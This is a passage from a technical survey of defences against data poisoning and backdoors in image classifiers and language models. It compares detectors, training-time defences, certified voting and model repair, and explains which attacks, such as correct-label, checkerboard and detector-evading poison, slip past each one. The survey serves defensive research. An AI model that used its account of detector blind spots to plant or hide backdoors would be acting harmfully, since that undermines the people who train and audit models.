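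| Narcissus | 12.1% / 8.5% | 9.3% / 26.7% | 22.1% / 17.5% | 92.1% / 4.3% |

The two 2018 methods work well on the 2017 attacks but poorly on most of the newer ones in the table. Against Narcissus, a correct-label attack, activation clustering flagged clean images almost three times as often as poisoned ones. Abbasi and colleagues explain that correct-label poisoned samples can lie among the ordinary images of their class, so label checks and simple spectral filters miss them.

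Saha and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2019. They tested spectral signatures against their hidden-trigger attack, specified which class was poisoned, and allowed the detector to flag more images than there were poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found about half.

### Recent detectors for images

*SCR*, the November 2026 detector whose threat model appeared earlier, tries to subtract the ordinary variation within a class before looking for poison. Like the 2018 methods, it trains a classifier on the untrusted data. It then uses the representations $h^r_j$ of trusted images with the same label to imitate the representation $h_i$ of each suspect image:

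$$\min_{w}\ \Big\|h_i-\sum_j w_{ij}h^r_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j w_{ij}^2,\qquad w_{ij}\ge0,\quad \sum_j w_{ij}=1.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ discourages the weights from concentrating on a few trusted images. The remainder, $r_i=h_i-\sum_j w_{ij}h^r_j$, is whatever the trusted images cannot explain.

A large remainder $r_i$ may only mean that image $i$ is unusual, so the detector looks for a shift $u_c$ that many images in class $c$ share. If the shift in one class is far larger than is typical of the other classes, the detector gives each image in that class the score $u_c\cdot r_i/\|u_c\|$. It then flags images that score higher than trusted images normally would.

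The detector caught at least 98.2% of the poisoned images in every test, across three datasets and twelve attacks, four of which were correct-label attacks. On average, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of the clean images on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.5% on the other two datasets. On every dataset, each of the eight rival detectors missed more than a fifth of the poisoned images in at least one attack. After the trainer removed the flagged images and retrained, the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average.

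The false alarms fall mainly on the target class. On CIFAR-10 with 500 mislabelled images and a visible patch, the reported rates imply that the detector removed about 491 poisoned images and 505 clean ones. If all 505 came from the target class, that class lost a tenth of its clean images. The detector removed nothing from datasets with no poison. Older detectors are less reliable on clean data. The combined spectral and clustering detector in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* raised false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 in some training runs, for reasons the paper could not explain.

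By default, *SCR* uses 30 trusted images per class, or 300 in total for CIFAR-10, and detection gets worse with far fewer. It also assumes a single target class. Most importantly, there is no evidence yet that it would detect as few poisoned images as the checkerboard attack uses, which is 0.4% of a class. Poisoned images made up at least about 9% of the target class in every main test.

A detector can find far fewer poisoned samples when the attack is designed to evade detectors of its type. In the same comparison, the detector FLARE found 97.8% of the poisoned images in an ordinary blending attack on CIFAR-10, but only 1.0% in a version built to evade detectors that examine representations.

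### Recent detectors for text

Scanning text for odd strings finds only some kinds of trigger. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested four ready-made scanners on prompts for models that generate both text and images. A scanner for gibberish flagged 70% of the prompts in which the trigger was a look-alike character, but all four scanners missed almost all the prompts in which it was an inserted word. Screening for harmful content can also miss poisoned samples, because they can look harmless, like the number lists that Clarke and colleagues used.

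A detector can look for the trigger's effect on the answer instead of the trigger itself. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) groups fine-tuning answers by their wording, since poisoned answers tend to resemble one another more than clean ones do. This should work less well if the attacker varies the answers.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each fine-tuning sample separately. They calculate how training on the sample would change the model's output layer, which gives a matrix of gradients. The matrix's singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$ measure how strong the change is in each of its main directions, and the score measures how evenly it is spread over them:

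$$H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l}\sigma_l},\qquad k=16.$$

The score is 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Clean samples tend to score low and poisoned ones high, so the program places the threshold in the gap between the two groups.

The tests covered four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, including a biblical writing style, with 10% of the data poisoned. The detector found every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations. It also found every poisoned sample when Zhao, Xu and colleagues tried to evade it by padding the questions and adding part of the correct answer. On four datasets with no poison, it wrongly removed less than 1% of the samples from three and 10.6% from the fourth. GraCeFul, an earlier detector that clusters gradients, removed 48% of the samples from that fourth dataset.

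Their explanation is that a poisoned sample has to teach the model both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger. A simpler explanation may be the length of the answer. The gradient matrix is a sum with one term per token, and every attack in these tests added the same invitation to click a malicious link, which makes a short answer much longer. If the fine-tuning loss counts only the answer, as is common, the extra length by itself spreads the gradient over more directions. Attacks whose answers are as short as the clean ones would be a better test.

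Scoring a sample takes 20 to 50 milliseconds with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 300 million documents would take 1,700 to 4,200 hours, which a large developer could divide among many processors. Web documents are longer than these questions, so they would probably take more time. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. The false alarm rates on the clean datasets ranged from 0.06% to 10.6%. At those rates, the method would wrongly flag between 180,000 and 32 million of the 300 million documents. Zhao, Xu and colleagues did not test the method on pretraining data.

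### Why every detector needs an assumption

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no detector can work against every possible trigger. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels correct. In the trained model, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the prediction towards "cat". But a dataset could contain many cats in hats by chance, and a model trained on it would learn the same thing, so nothing in the data distinguishes the attack from a coincidence.

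Normally trained models can also have triggers that nobody planted. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can change an ordinary ImageNet model's prediction to "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched for such triggers in normally trained models and then applied activation clustering to images that carried them. The method could not distinguish sets that contained triggered images from entirely clean sets.

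A detector therefore depends on an assumption about the attack or the clean data, and an attacker can try to violate that assumption. High-loss filters rely on the labels being wrong. Spectral signatures and activation clustering rely on the network representing poisoned and clean samples differently. Other methods rely on the trigger being small, or on poisoned training samples not helping the model classify clean ones.

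Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a feature $\phi$, such as "contains a hat", let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average confidence in the given label on images with the feature, when exactly $k$ other images with that feature were in its training data. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image:

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

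They assume that, for some margin $\delta>0$,

$$s_{\text{trigger}}(b\,N_p)\ \ge\ \delta+s_\phi(b\,N_p)$$

for every other feature $\phi$ that appears in the same number of images, $N_p$. Here $b$ is the share of the dataset used to train each model, usually one half. The advantage of this assumption is that an attacker cannot easily violate it without weakening the attack. The trigger must have little effect when no poisoned samples are present and a large effect when all of them are, so its strength must be high somewhere in between. If a natural feature is stronger still, an attacker could use that as a trigger instead, and a defender would have no reason to worry more about the planted one.

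To use the assumption, the trainer has to measure the strength of features without knowing what they are. Khaddaj and colleagues train many models on random parts of the dataset and estimate how much including each training image changes the result for every other image. They prove that, if these estimates are accurate enough relative to $\delta$, the poisoned images are the group of $N_p$ images that most strongly support one another's labels. Finding that group exactly takes too long, so they search for it approximately and score each image by how often it appears in the groups they find.

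They tested this on eight CIFAR-10 attacks, four with mislabelled poisoned images and four with correctly labelled ones. After they removed the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in one case) and retrained, the model labelled 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In the attack with 1.5% mislabelled images and the most effective trigger, activation clustering left accuracy on triggered images at 20% and spectral signatures raised it only to 31%. An earlier method, which assumes that training on poisoned samples does not improve performance on clean ones, did slightly better than theirs on six of the attacks and worse on the other two, in which the attacker added the trigger to correctly labelled images without otherwise altering them.

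Each experiment required training 100,000 models, which is practical only for small networks. The assumption also failed once. When 5% of the images were poisoned, half of the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead fixed this. But Khaddaj and colleagues found the cause by examining images they knew to be poisoned, which a trainer could not do.

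### Checking where the data came from

Records of who supplied each sample can help the trainer without any assumption about what the trigger looks like. Most simply, the trainer can use them to limit how many samples it accepts from one person or website. Such a limit does little against an attacker who posts single comments on thousands of sites, because no site supplies more than a few poisoned documents.

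The contributor-aware defence of Dawson and colleagues, described earlier, trains classifiers on different people's labels and combines their predictions by vote. On German traffic signs, the vote raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.5% to 97.6%. On MNIST, it raised that accuracy from 9.8% to 97.1% but lowered accuracy on ordinary digits from 99.0% to 97.6%. The trainer doesn't have to identify the attacker or delete any data.

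The defence keeps each contributor's wrong labels out of the other classifiers' training, so attacks that use correct labels may get around it. The other classifiers still train on the attacker's images without labels, and many methods of training on unlabelled images have the model guess the missing labels. The model would probably guess the target class for a correctly labelled poisoned image, which would link the trigger to that class in every classifier. Training one model per contributor is also impractical for web text with millions of authors.

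For pretraining, Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. If the trainer keeps a random tenth of anonymous pages, an attacker has to get ten times as many poisoned documents into the crawl. The trainer also discards nine tenths of the clean anonymous pages, a large loss when web crawls supply nearly all available text. Trusted sources are not always safe either, since a Wikipedia snapshot can contain well-timed malicious edits.

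## Can the trainer stop a backdoor by changing the training or repairing the model?

A trainer who has not found every poisoned sample can still try to keep the model from learning the trigger. Only an honest trainer can do this, because it requires control of the loss, the labels and the training settings. Anyone who has the model's parameters, including a user who downloaded the model, can try to repair it after training.

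### Unlearning what the model learns too quickly

Networks often learn a trigger sooner than ordinary content. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 under nine attacks, each with 10% of the images poisoned. The loss on poisoned images always fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, and in six attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data. The two-weight classifier described earlier learned the content first, but only because a single number represented all of the content. Networks take far longer to learn the content of real photographs than to learn a fixed patch.

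The defence uses this difference in two stages. In the first 20 of 100 passes, the trainer replaces each image's loss $L_i$ with

$$\operatorname{sign}(L_i-\gamma)\,L_i,\qquad \gamma=0.5.$$

A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the label a probability of about 61%. If an image's loss falls below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean images therefore stay near the threshold, while many poisoned ones drop well below it because the network learns them quickly. The trainer then selects the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In the remaining passes, training lowers the loss on all the other images and raises it on that 1%, so the network unlearns the link between trigger and label.

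Deleting the 500 images isolated on CIFAR-10 would not be enough, because at least 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned images would stay in the training set. Unlearning on the 500 outweighs the effect of the remaining poisoned images. Against a simple patch, unlearning held the attack success rate to 5.0% even when half of the dataset was poisoned.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. The attacks that still succeeded most often were one that combines features of ordinary images (29.8%), one that uses a different trigger for each image (18.5%) and one that blends a picture into the whole image (16.2%). Clean accuracy averaged 84.8%, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary network trained on clean data. Some of the protection may come from data augmentation, which Li, Koren and colleagues used for the defended networks but not for the undefended ones.

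The method has not been shown to work against very small amounts of poison. If only 20 images are poisoned, as in the checkerboard attack, at least 480 of the 500 isolated images are clean. Unlearning those clean images reduces accuracy only slightly, since accuracy fell by just 0.7 points when the whole dataset was clean. But it is not known whether the 20 poisoned images would be among the 500.

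A newer defence deliberately lets part of the network learn the backdoor. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, the trainer adds a decoy branch alongside the main one and uses extra loss terms to keep the two separate. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate quickly fell to 0% in the main branch but stayed at 100% in the decoy. The trainer has to separate both the branches' internal features and their predictions. Separating only the features failed in every test, because the final classifier could still adapt to the backdoor.

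### Learning features without labels

A backdoor links a trigger to a label, so a network trained without labels cannot learn that link. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the internal representations of poisoned images in networks trained with and without labels. The poisoned images formed their own cluster when the network was trained with labels, but lay near images of their true class when it was trained without them.

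Their defence has three stages:

1. The trainer removes all labels and teaches the network to give two altered copies of the same image similar representations. The alterations are strong enough to damage many triggers.
2. The trainer freezes those features and fits only the final layers, using all the labels. A mislabelled image now looks like an outlier and has a high loss. The trainer keeps the half of the dataset with the lowest loss.
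3. The trainer discards the other half's labels but not its images, and fine-tunes the whole network on both halves.

This method flags examples with high loss, whereas Anti-Backdoor Learning flags those with low loss. They differ because an ordinary network can use the trigger to predict the wrong label, but features learned without labels contain little information about the trigger.

On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, the defence cut the success rates of three attacks that use mislabelled images from at least 98% to at most 1.7%, and clean accuracy fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. Against the attack of Turner and colleagues, which uses correctly labelled images, success fell to 0.3% or less and clean accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points. When Huang and colleagues replaced the first stage with ordinary training on labels, the attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. With only the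 first two stages, the attacks succeeded 5% to 7% of the time, but accuracy was only about 82%. The third stage recovered most of the lost accuracy.

The main drawback is the computing time. The three stages take roughly 4, 0.6 and 2 times as much computation as standard training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put the overall slowdown at 3 to 12 times.

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and had the entire clean dataset. This attacker designed a trigger to make poisoned images cluster together even in features learned without labels. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against ordinary training and 1.0% of the time against the defence, probably because the trainer's network developed different features from the attacker's.

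A correct-label attack could be harder to stop if it adds only a trigger pattern to its images. The images in Turner and colleagues' attack also contain noise that makes them resemble other classes, which may explain why the second stage removed all but 13 of 1,250. The checkerboard attack adds its pattern to ordinary images of the target class, so their loss may be low enough to keep their labels. The third stage would then train on them, and 20 such images are enough to create a backdoor under standard training.

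Huang and colleagues exclude attacks on label-free learning itself because, they say, these require control over more than the data. But *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* describes an attack that planted a backdoor using only poisoned images and captions, though captions provide some of the information that labels would.

### Limiting the influence of each sample

Another approach limits how far any one sample can move the parameters. It comes from differential privacy, a field that tries to prevent a trained model from revealing whether a particular record was in its data. For a batch of $B$ samples with gradients $g_i$, the training program uses

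$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big)+\text{random noise}\right),$$

which shortens any gradient longer than $C$ and then adds noise to hide what remains of a few samples' influence.

The two-weight classifier shows why this could help. When the content weight reaches 3, each clean image has a gradient of length 0.047, while each poisoned image has one of length 1.35 because its label contradicts its content. Setting $C=0.1$ leaves the clean gradients unchanged but reduces the combined pull of the five poisoned images on the trigger weight from 4.76 to 0.35. The trigger weight still grows, but much more slowly, and the added noise can outweigh the remaining pull.

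Unusual but clean samples also have large gradients, so clipping stops the model from learning them properly. When Huang and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, the best settings they found still cut clean accuracy from about 94% to between 44% and 53%, and the attacks succeeded 15% to 40% of the time. A milder version was enough against a correct-label attack with only 300 poisoned images, leaving accuracy at 82% to 88% and attack success at 4% to 9%. Decoupled training still did better on both measures.

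### Measuring and tuning a pipeline's resistance

Many trainers will not rebuild their training process to stop an attack that may never happen. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose using trainers' existing automatic search for good settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. The search normally maximises accuracy, and they add resistance to backdoors as a second goal.

A trainer can measure resistance to backdoors by poisoning their own data with a test backdoor at increasing rates. The "resistance point" is roughly the poisoning rate at which the backdoor's success is halfway between its lowest and highest values. The test backdoor is a random pattern covering 5% of the input, which a network learns very easily. The assumption is that a trigger this large is hardly worth planting, so a real attacker would use a smaller or subtler one and need to poison more of the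 data.

The search starts by finding the most accurate settings and their resistance point. It then poisons the data at twice that rate and looks for settings $\lambda$ that maximise

$$a\cdot\text{clean accuracy}(\lambda)-(1-a)\cdot\text{backdoor success}(\lambda).$$

A trainer willing to give up 3 points of accuracy to lower backdoor success by 100 points would set $a$ to $100/103$, or about 0.97. The table gives the results, with resistance points converted to numbers of poisoned samples.

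| Dataset | Clean accuracy before and after | Poisoned samples at the resistance point, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 3 → 16 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.7% → 90.5% | 21 → 72 |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 50 → 197 |
| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 51 → 128 |
| RTE (text, 2,490 samples) | 70.2% → 68.9% | 10 → 39 |

The new settings also helped against four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10, raising the resistance point for each by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. For one of the four, a strengthened version of the correct-label attack Narcissus, it rose from about 9 poisoned images to 33. Larger gains reduced accuracy much more, by 15 percentage points for a ninefold increase in the resistance point and by 42 for a hundredfold increase.

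Training settings that resist backdoors reduce accuracy most on rare classes. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat images from CIFAR-10, these settings reduced accuracy on the remaining cats. A network that ignores small groups of unusual samples will also ignore some clean ones.

The resistance point is meant to be a lower limit on the poison any realistic attack needs, but later attacks cast doubt on this. One poisoned image with a checkerboard trigger gave 74.4% success on CIFAR-10, whereas the test backdoor needs three poisoned images to be half effective. The two training processes differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But the checkerboard covers the whole image, is hard to see and hardly affects an unpoisoned model, so the argument that large triggers are pointless does not apply to it. A trainer can still use the resistance point to compare settings,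 and could add a checkerboard as a second test.

### A guarantee by majority vote

All of these defences have only experimental support, and a new attack could defeat them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee that holds however the attacker makes the poisoned samples. The trainer splits the dataset into $k$ parts, trains a separate classifier on each part and lets the classifiers vote. A hash of each sample determines which part it goes into, so adding one sample does not move any others and can change at most one vote.

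Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. The number of added or removed samples that cannot change the result is

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class has a lower number and 0 otherwise, because the lower-numbered class wins a tie.

Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a picture of a frog. "Frog" (class 6) gets 34 votes, "cat" (class 3) gets 9, and the other 7 are spread over the remaining classes. Then $\rho=(34-10)/2=12$. In the worst case, 12 poisoned samples turn 12 frog votes into cat votes, which leaves frog ahead by 22 to 21. A thirteenth would make cat the winner. If the attacker alters existing samples instead of adding new ones, the prediction is guaranteed to withstand only 6 changes, because an altered sample can move from one part to another and so affect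 two votes.

The guarantee also works in reverse, so a trainer can use it without knowing whether the data are poisoned. If classifiers trained on the suspect data produce this margin, and at most 12 samples were poisoned, then training without those samples would have given the same answer. This also covers inputs with a trigger, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) points out that it assumes the trigger would not fool classifiers trained on clean data.

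Accuracy drops because each classifier learns from so little data. With 50 parts, a CIFAR-10 classifier trains on about 1,000 images and is right 56% of the time on its own. The vote raises accuracy to 70.2%, and half of the test images are both correctly classified and safe against 9 added samples. Using 250 parts lowers accuracy to 55.7% and the typical guarantee to 5 samples, because weaker classifiers disagree more. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn from a few examples, so 3,000 parts still give 93.4% accuracy and a typical guarantee of 509 samples.

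The method works much better against an attacker who can change only labels, because every classifier can then share features learned without labels from all the images. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.0%, and the typical guarantee covered up to 392 changed labels.

Wang and Feizi tried the general method on a larger problem, 1.28 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network was right 52.5% of the time, but three voting networks were right only 35.9% of the time and sixteen only 18.3%. Computing time was less of a problem. They made each network narrower as the number of parts grew, so training all sixteen took 2.9 hours, against 5.3 for the single network, though classifying the test images took about six times as long.

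With 16 parts, the guarantee can cover at most 8 poisoned samples. Voting gives a little protection beyond that. Wang and Feizi put a black square on mislabelled images and measured the attack success rate.

| Poisoned images | Single network | Vote of 16 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 64 | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% |

The attacker needs about three times as many poisoned images to reach 70% success against the vote as against the single network. If only the number of poisoned images per network mattered, the attacker would need about sixteen times as many, since each network receives a sixteenth of them. A small network trained on a small part of the data evidently learns this trigger from fewer examples.

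*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee somewhat by reusing each sample in several classifiers in a controlled way. If accurate classification takes at least $n$ samples, a dataset of $N$ samples can supply only about $N/n$ accurate classifiers, and *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that no defence can tolerate many more poisoned samples than that. If the conjecture holds, partitioning is already within a constant factor of the best possible, as long as the classifiers learn from as few samples as any method can.

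### Repairing a trained model

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on data known to be clean. The result depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model that had a patch backdoor, using a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. At a learning rate of 0.001, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. At 0.01, success fell to 15.7% and accuracy to 90.7%. At 0.1, success fell to 5.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.6%. A correct-label attack with 1,250 poisoned images still succeeded more than 96% of the time after fine-tuning at 0.01.

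Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, because some of them may only detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues found such neurons in their traffic-sign model. In the comparison by Li, Koren and colleagues, pruning followed by fine-tuning lowered the average success rate of ten attacks only from 97.7% to 75.1%, so most of these backdoors must also use neurons that the model needs to classify clean images.

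A defender can also try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to a given class $t$:

$$\min_{r,u}\ \sum_x L\big(f((1-r)\odot x+r\odot u),\,t\big)+\lambda\sum_j |r_j|.$$

Here $u$ is the patch's pattern, $r$ is a mask showing where it goes, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large mask. The defender repeats the search for every class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, that class is probably the attacker's target. The defender then adds the reconstructed patch to clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on them.

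This works when the trigger resembles a small patch. Huang and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of a patch attack on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 2.3% and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. It had almost no effect on the warping attack, which still succeeded 98.5% of the time, because no small patch imitates a warp. The patch attack still succeeded 32.2% of the time on a subset of ImageNet.

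### Other triggers after a repair

A repair that neutralises the attacker's trigger may leave other ways to activate the same backdoor. To look for them, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026) first measures the trigger's effect inside the network as a direction $d$, the average representation of triggered images minus that of clean images. Moving clean images' representations along $d$ raised the probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%.

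For each image, the search then finds a faint change that produces the target label and also moves the representation along $d$:

$$\max_{x'}\ -L\big(f(x'),t\big)+\beta\,F(x')\cdot d,$$

where $F(x')$ is the internal representation and $\beta$ sets how much the direction counts. The paper tested this on CIFAR-10 models after two kinds of repair. BAN fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, and attention distillation trains it to imitate the internal activity of a clean model.

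| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | New triggers after BAN | Original trigger after distillation | New triggers after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Separate trigger for each image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

It is unclear how much of this success comes from the backdoor. The search computes each new trigger for a single image with full access to the model, which is also how ordinary adversarial examples are made. The paper's comparison with clean models covers only the original triggers, not the search for new ones. An ordinary adversarial search that ignored $d$ succeeded at least 97% of the time against the unrepaired models in three of the four CIFAR-10 attacks, with pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255. A fair test would run the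 search for new triggers on models trained without poison and compare the success rates.

The result also matters less for a data-only attacker than for one who has the model, because a data-only attacker cannot compute these triggers on the repaired network and would have to use a surrogate model. The paper leaves for future work whether the new triggers transfer between models and whether one pattern could work on many images. The result still gives defenders a reason not to treat a low success rate for the original trigger as proof that the backdoor is gone.

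### Applying these defences to language models

Most of these methods depend on features of image classification that language models lack. Anti-Backdoor Learning compares losses after 20 passes through the data, but pretraining uses most documents only once or a few times. Fine-tuning usually involves less data and can repeat it, so poisoned text may still stand out there by its low loss, as it did in the test of poisoned benchmarks described earlier. Decoupled training removes the labels, but pretraining has no separate labels because the text is both the input and the answer.

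Partitioning leaves each model with little data. To guarantee that 250 poisoned documents cannot change an answer, a trainer needs at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them leaves 520 million each, enough for a model with 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Running all 500 would take about as much computation as running one 13-billion-parameter model, but the answers would be closer in quality to those of the small models. Voting is also awkward when correct answers can be worded differently.

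Tuning the training settings is easier to transfer to language models, at least for fine-tuning. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the learning rate had an effect, which suggests that ordinary settings matter for language models too. *Mithridates* trained 459 models for each dataset in its two searches. Each model took minutes to train on CIFAR-10, but such a search would be impossible for a large pretraining run. A trainer could search on small models, but would then have to check that the settings still resist backdoors at full size.

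Reconstructing a trigger is harder in text than in images because words, unlike pixels, cannot be adjusted gradually. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers. The defender must also guess the target output, which could be any behaviour rather than, say, one of ten image classes.

The table compares the defences in the experiments above. The losses in accuracy come from different networks and attacks, so they are only a rough guide.

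| Defence | What it assumes | Main cost | Attacks tested | Language models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | The network learns poisoned samples faster than clean ones | 0.7 points of accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Ten on images, mostly with 10% poisoned | None |
| Decoupled training | Features learned without labels don't separate poisoned images from their true class | 3 to 12 times the training time; 2 to 5 points on CIFAR-10 | Four on images, mostly with 2.5% or 5% poisoned | None |
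| Clipped, noisy gradients | The backdoor depends on a few samples with large gradients | More than 40 points on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoned | The same four | None |
| Tuned settings (*Mithridates*) | A large patch is the easiest backdoor to learn | 1 to 3 points; hundreds of training runs | A test patch on images and text; four other attacks on images | BERT, 109 million parameters |
| Partition and vote | The attacker supplies no more samples than the margin covers | 17 to 34 points on small ImageNet pictures | Any attack within the margin, by proof; a black square beyond it | None |
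| Clean fine-tuning | The trainer has clean data that affects the backdoor | From almost nothing to most of the accuracy, depending on the learning rate | Patch, blending, warp and correct-label attacks on images | Up to 8 billion parameters, as ordinary post-training, with mixed results |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | The backdoor uses neurons that clean inputs do not need | About 3 points on CIFAR-10 | Ten on images | None |
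| Trigger reconstruction | The trigger resembles a small patch | Up to 2 points on CIFAR-10 | Four on images; failed against the warp | None |
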